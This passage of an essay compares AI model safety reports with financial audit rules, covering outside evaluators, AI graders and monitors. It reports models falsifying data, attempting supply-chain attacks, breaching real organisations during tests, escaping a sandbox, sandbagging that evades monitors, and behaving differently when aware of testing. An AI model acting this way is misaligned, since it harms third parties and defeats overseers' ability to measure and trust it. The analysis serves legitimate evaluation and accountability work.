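| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days with a near-final version, two of them with the chain of thought visible |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, laboratory-related tasks, refusals | A pre-release version, one trained not to refuse, and two with safeguards |
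| Irregular | Skill at cyberattacks | Isolated test systems without public internet access |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other content | 1,810 selected attacks on a version with safeguards |
| Four unnamed private firms | Ways around the safeguards | A testing interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request |

The entry for Apollo, which specialises in testing for deception, is the closest to a proper audit reference. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found to be substantial evidence about Astra in either direction, because it had little time and because Astra wrote that it might be in a test in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI printed that reservation, as a lead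 auditor would have to if it referred to Apollo's work.

The four private firms are harder to assess because readers don't have their names and so cannot look up their records. According to OpenAI, the firms found no way around the safeguards that met its criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI asks them to submit their attacks so that it can reproduce and fix any weakness. This is a good check on the attacks they report, but it does not reveal attacks they never thought to try.

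OpenAI describes these outside tests but does not give their share of all testing, so a reader cannot work out a figure like B's 22 percent. Anthropic's phrase "the majority" could mean that 51 percent of testing was in-house, or 99 percent. Even an exact share would need explaining, because a developer could count SecureBio's 322 questions as external or as its own.

Both companies state the overall conclusions as their own. OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for launch after a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group. An internal report informed that decision, and OpenAI publishes only a summary of it because some details could help attackers. Anthropic judges that the risk from automated AI research is low, and writes that test findings from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, are "consistent with" that judgement. Anthropic's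 July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists UK AISI's tests on simulated networks alongside the company's own cyber evaluations.

The developers seem to take responsibility for the whole report because they draw the conclusion themselves, although they also name outside evaluators, as an American auditor would when dividing responsibility. How far they vouch for the outside work is less clear. For example, OpenAI writes that Irregular "reported" running its tests without internet access, a claim that a lead auditor with sole responsibility could not simply repeat.

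### Why an evaluator's own report matters

UK AISI's work on Astra shows what readers can lose when they see only the developer's summary. AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people use. OpenAI reports such attempts in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

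OpenAI included this result in the body of the card, with AISI's warning that Astra might behave differently outside a simulation. But in the opening overview, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and does not mention AISI's result. OpenAI's summary of the test also gives no figure for Sol.

AISI reported its results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the card appeared. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally screen requests, were switched off. The 29.2 percent may come from a different version of the test than the 60 in 499, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict. The comparison with Sol is the important addition because the newer model did worse on this test.

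OpenAI's overall claim may still be right. Astra did much better than Sol in most of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and AISI was still investigating whether Astra attacked because it had guessed that the targets were simulated. But a reader of the card alone could not have known that an outside evaluator's comparison favored Sol. American audit rules address this problem by requiring the company to file the referred-to auditor's report, and a developer could similarly publish each evaluator's report with its own.

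### When a test causes harm

Tests of AI models can also harm people who never read the report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in July in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI treated the failure as its own, writing that it then imposed strict controls on its training and evaluations to fix the weaknesses the incident had exposed.

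Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In its September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

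Calling a test network "misconfigured" describes a cause, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the result. Suppose a developer hires a contractor to build an isolated test network, the contractor leaves an internet connection open, and the model uses it to attack a hospital. The contractor made that mistake, but it did not train the model, which attacked a system nobody had told it to attack. The developer could also have tried to reach the internet from inside the network before the test began, which might have taken a few minutes.

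Divided responsibility makes little sense for the hospital, because a reference informs people who rely on a report, and the hospital didn't rely on one. The hospital should be able to hold the developer responsible, and the developer can try to recover the cost from the contractor. This is an inference from the purpose of the audit rules, and courts may decide differently under ordinary liability law.

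In a less serious incident, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported this and rated it "low severity". The rating may be right, but Anthropic has an interest in judging the failure minor. If it also published the partner's rating, readers could see whether the two agreed.

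### An invented report

Suppose a developer publishes a safety report based on 1,000 test scenarios. The developer ran 780 of them, and an outside evaluator, Evaluator E, ran the other 220, or 22 percent. Evaluator E's scenarios test whether the model attacks computer systems outside its assigned task. The developer has said it will not release a model that does so in more than 5 percent of scenarios.

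Evaluator E reports attacks in 3 of the 220 scenarios, or 1.4 percent. But in the 60 hardest scenarios, the simulated network was down, so the model couldn't have attacked anything, and Evaluator E's scoring program recorded all 60 as passes. If the network had worked, the model would have attacked in 15 of them. The true figure is 18 of 220, or 8.2 percent, well above the limit.

Like the 30 million in B's receivables, this error is entirely within one evaluator's part. The developer's 780 scenarios concern other risks, so adding the results together doesn't expose it.

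If the developer followed the American rule and divided responsibility, its report might include this paragraph:

> We did not test whether the model attacks systems outside its assigned task. Evaluator E ran those tests, which make up 22 percent of the scenarios in this report. Evaluator E had five days with a near-final version of the model and could not read its chain of thought. Our conclusion on that risk is based solely on Evaluator E's report, which we publish with this one. Evaluator E considers five days too short to rule out rarer kinds of attack.

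The words "all of our evidence on that risk" matter more than the 22 percent. Unlike a subsidiary's share of assets, Evaluator E's share of scenarios doesn't give even a rough idea of how much an error there could matter. A developer can cut that share to 5 percent by adding hundreds of easy tests on other subjects, without learning anything more about attacks.

Before publishing this paragraph, the developer would have to meet conditions like those in AS 1206. It would tell Evaluator E that it planned to rely on Evaluator E's report. Evaluator E would confirm in writing that it had no shares in the developer or other ties that could bias it, and state which testing method it had followed. The developer would then check that Evaluator E had tested the right version of the model and that the results had been copied correctly.

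Someone would also have to convert scores that follow different rules, just as a subsidiary's accounts must be converted when they follow foreign standards. Suppose a model refuses to answer 20 of 100 dangerous questions and gets 44 of the other 80 right. Its plain score is 44 percent. OpenAI also reports a score that counts refusals as successes, to avoid underestimating what the model can do, which would be 64 percent here. SecureBio leaves out the refused questions, which would give 55 percent. All three methods are defensible, but a reader who compared one evaluator's 55 percent with another's 64 percent would mistake a difference in scoring rules for a difference in performance.

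None of these steps would reveal that the network was down. Evaluator E could be independent, competent and honest, and still not have noticed.

If a lead evaluator took sole responsibility instead, it would have to supervise the work. Adapted from the audit standards, its checks would be roughly these:

1. Find out who at Evaluator E designed the tests, what experience they have with simulated networks, and whether they have ties to the developer.
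2. Tell Evaluator E about known risks, for example that the model tended to look for shortcuts after several failed attempts.
3. Agree before the tests what counts as an attack and what rate would be too high.
4. Review the planned scenarios, and first run them on a version of the model that has instructions to attack. If even that version gets through 60 scenarios without a recorded attack, something is wrong with the test.
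5. Read complete records of some scenarios, including ones that the model passed.
6. Obtain every suspicious result, including those that Evaluator E considered too minor to report.
7. Decide whether the evidence is enough, and if not, repeat or extend the tests.

The fourth check would expose the fault before the real tests began, and the fifth would very probably expose it afterwards. Of the 217 recorded passes, 60 came from scenarios with no working network, so ten passes chosen at random would include at least one of those about 96 percent of the time. The reader would still have to notice the connection errors, but that is far easier than spotting an invented reply from one of B's customers.

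### Who should supervise

The developer is poorly placed to do this job because its own product is being evaluated, even though it knows the model best and can provide access quickly. If it can tell Evaluator E to change its scenarios, it can remove the ones the model fails, and readers could not tell whether it had. Similarly, an auditor would not let the group's managers review the audit working papers and decide whether the auditor had done enough.

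The audit rules therefore fit better if the lead evaluator is a separate organisation. It would supervise Evaluator E and also examine the developer's 780 scenarios, which nobody outside the company has checked. Evaluator E has not done enough work so far to take on this role, just as an accounting firm that had audited 22 percent of a group, while the managers vouched for the rest, could not sign an opinion on the whole.

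For the same reason, the disclosure paragraph above could mislead. In a group audit, "we did not audit 22 percent" implies that the lead auditor has audited the other 78 percent, but in the invented report, the 22 percent is the only part that an independent evaluator has examined. The developer would need to add that it ran the remaining tests itself and that no outside evaluator had reviewed them.

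Until independent lead evaluators exist, the developer should answer for the whole report. It built the model, chose Evaluator E, decided how many days of access to give, and will decide whether to release the model. Evaluator E should answer for its own findings, under its own name, in a report that the developer can correct on points of fact but cannot edit. The developer can check the records for broken tests and publish what it found, which keeps most of the benefit of supervision without giving the developer control over the conclusion. This arrangement is an inference from the audit rules and the evidence on naming and supervision; neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed it in its card.

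### AI models as graders

The argument changes when the second evaluator is software. A developer may run tens of thousands of tests, more than people can read, so it uses an AI model to determine which answers pass. In OpenAI's card, AI graders classify the severity of misbehaviour, check whether a model cheated on a training task, and confirm that a model broke into a system in the intended way.

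An AI grader cannot pay damages or a fine, and it has no licence to lose. Replacing it does not make the next grader more careful, the way dismissing an audit firm might make the next firm more careful. A developer can therefore divide responsibility only with the organisation that built or runs the grader, and only if that organisation has agreed to answer for how the grader performs on that particular task.

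For many graders no such organisation exists. When OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to examine Astra, it has built the model under test, the grader and the test, so any mistake by the grader is OpenAI's own. SecureBio is likewise responsible for the panel of AI models it uses to judge whether an answer amounted to a refusal. If an evaluator uses another company's model as a grader, the evaluator chose the model and wrote its instructions, while the company that built it probably doesn't know that the test took place.

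Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 includes a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment". A review like this may well find mistakes, as a spelling checker does. But Anthropic is responsible for both the assessment and the review, so the review doesn't give readers a second party to hold responsible.

Responsibility is divided when an evaluation uses a publicly available grader. OpenAI used the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark that asks a model to find flaws in software. OpenAI found that the grader could not reliably trace a failure to the right part of the code, so even perfect work could not have earned a perfect score. It added a second AI agent to examine each case and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers. The maintainers ought to fix the grader, but a reader could reasonably expect OpenAI to answer for the scores it published.

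### What graders miss

An AI grader is easier to test than a lead auditor's review, because researchers can plant failures and count how many it finds. OpenAI did this with the monitors that check Astra's work for misbehaviour, and the results varied greatly.

When OpenAI told Astra to break into a decoy system, a monitor that could see everything the model did caught every successful attack. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, was much harder to catch. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on coding tasks, the first layer of its production monitor flagged fewer than half of the cases. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, the monitor flagged 2.1 percent. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

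A single accuracy figure for a grader is therefore not much use, because the grader could deserve trust when it judges whether a model attacked a decoy but almost no trust when it judges whether the model was trying its best.

This also affects how to read one of the main comparisons in the Astra card. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a drop of 53 percent. OpenAI writes that it identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, but it also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore reflect less evidence in Astra's chain of thought rather than better behaviour.

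OpenAI doesn't make this argument, though it advises readers to consider the results alongside the limits of monitoring. The argument is also unlikely to explain the whole difference. Many serious actions, such as deleting files without permission, are visible whatever the model writes beforehand, and Astra did better than Sol on several tests in which the outcome was plain from the model's actions.

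### Graders that share mistakes

Adding a second grader helps less if both graders tend to miss the same failures. Suppose each misses 10 percent of failures. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 10 of 1,000 failures. But graders that come from the same developer and have learned from similar data may find the same cases difficult. If 8 of every 10 failures that one misses also get past the other, both will miss 80 of 1,000. The second grader then doubles the amount of grading but catches only 20 of the 100 failures the first one missed.

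To reduce this risk, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biological requests separately from the classifiers that screen those requests, so that the two are less likely to fail together. In one set of attack tests, it also used a model that had not helped produce Astra's training data to write half of the prompts.

A model can also learn its grader's mistakes. In a test of DNA design, OpenAI scored each design with BPNet, a family of models that predict how strongly proteins bind to DNA. A high score meant only that BPNet predicted the design would work, and the design might still fail in a laboratory. OpenAI is dropping the test, partly because it expects it to become harder to tell a model that understands biology from one that copies BPNet's errors.

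The closest equivalent in auditing may be two firms in the same network. An auditor can at least ask an outside firm to look at B's receivables. For AI graders, the outside check would be a grader from another developer, a laboratory experiment, or a person.

### Checking a grader's passes by hand

Suppose a grader reads 10,000 conversations, passes 9,900 and fails 100. The developer's limit is 150 failures, so the model seems to be well within it.

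The missed failures are among the 9,900 passes, although people often check the failures, because false alarms are annoying and there are only 100 failures to read. So a member of staff reads 200 passes, chosen at random, and finds 2 that should have failed. That is 1 percent of the sample, which suggests about 99 missed failures among all the passes. If the 100 failures the grader found were genuine, the total is about 199, and the model is over the limit.

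The estimate is rough because the sample contains only two mistakes. The usual 95 percent range is about 12 to 350 missed failures, for a total between 112 and 450. The developer can't tell from this sample whether the model meets its limit, and so has to read more.

Even if all 200 sampled passes had been correct, the rest could easily include as many as 147 missed failures, bringing the total to 247. To be 95 percent confident that the total is no more than 150, the developer would need to check nearly 600 passes and find no mistakes. At ten minutes each, that would take about 100 hours, which seems a small amount of work to support a claim about a model that millions of people may use.

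A person checking the grader's work will make the same mistake as the grader if the record doesn't show that the simulated network was down, or if the model hid what it was doing. The evaluator should therefore also plant known failures among the conversations and count how many the grader catches, as OpenAI did with its monitors. The planted failures show which kinds the grader tends to miss, but the evaluator still needs a person to read conversations at random to estimate how many failures got through in the actual test.

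Since a grader can't answer for its work, its operator should publish enough for others to judge how it was checked. One sentence might be enough: "Two people independently read 200 of the 9,900 passes and disagreed with the grader on 2." The grader also leaves a complete record of its work, and anyone with access can rerun it, which nearly meets the incentive model's condition that the other party's effort be visible. That favours leaving responsibility with whoever runs the grader, because only cost stops them from checking it.

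### Where the comparison with auditing fails

Auditors test accounts against published accounting rules, even though they disagree about judgements. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules. OpenAI said it was "difficult" to set thresholds for three of its new biological tests, and it set them provisionally with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. It is already considering dropping two other tests because newer models score so highly that the results are no longer very informative.

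Without shared definitions, two honest evaluators can appear to contradict each other. Irregular reported that Astra had not successfully attacked a "fully hardened" target, meaning one with strong defences. OpenAI's own experts reported that Astra had broken through the defences of a "hardened" operating system. Both statements may be true, because Irregular may have meant stronger defences than OpenAI did. OpenAI relied on the more worrying evidence and placed Astra in its highest category of cyber risk. A less cautious developer could have quoted Irregular instead, and readers would have had no agreed definition to support an objection.

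AI evaluators also face little of the legal pressure that auditors do. They generally need no licence, and no body like the PCAOB inspects their files. No law comparable to Section 11 lets people who relied on a system card sue an evaluator that agreed to be named in it. An evaluator mainly risks its reputation, and only if the developer names it.

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Auditors do not face this difficulty with a customer's unpaid bill, which stays the same whether or not they look at it. In its simulation of employees' coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of test awareness in 9.6 percent of Astra's attempts and 2.8 percent of Sol's. Good supervision of an evaluator can't fully correct for this, because the evaluator can do everything properly and still measure only how the model behaves in tests.

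Evaluators also depend on the developer for access. Apollo could not compare Astra's awareness of being tested with Sol's because it had never had access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with an older model. During UK AISI's tests, the interface left out up to 80 percent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning in long cyber tasks. Unlike a British lead auditor, who has a legal right to another UK firm's papers, an AI evaluator usually has only what the developer agrees to provide. After a harsh report, the developer might give the evaluator less time with its next model.
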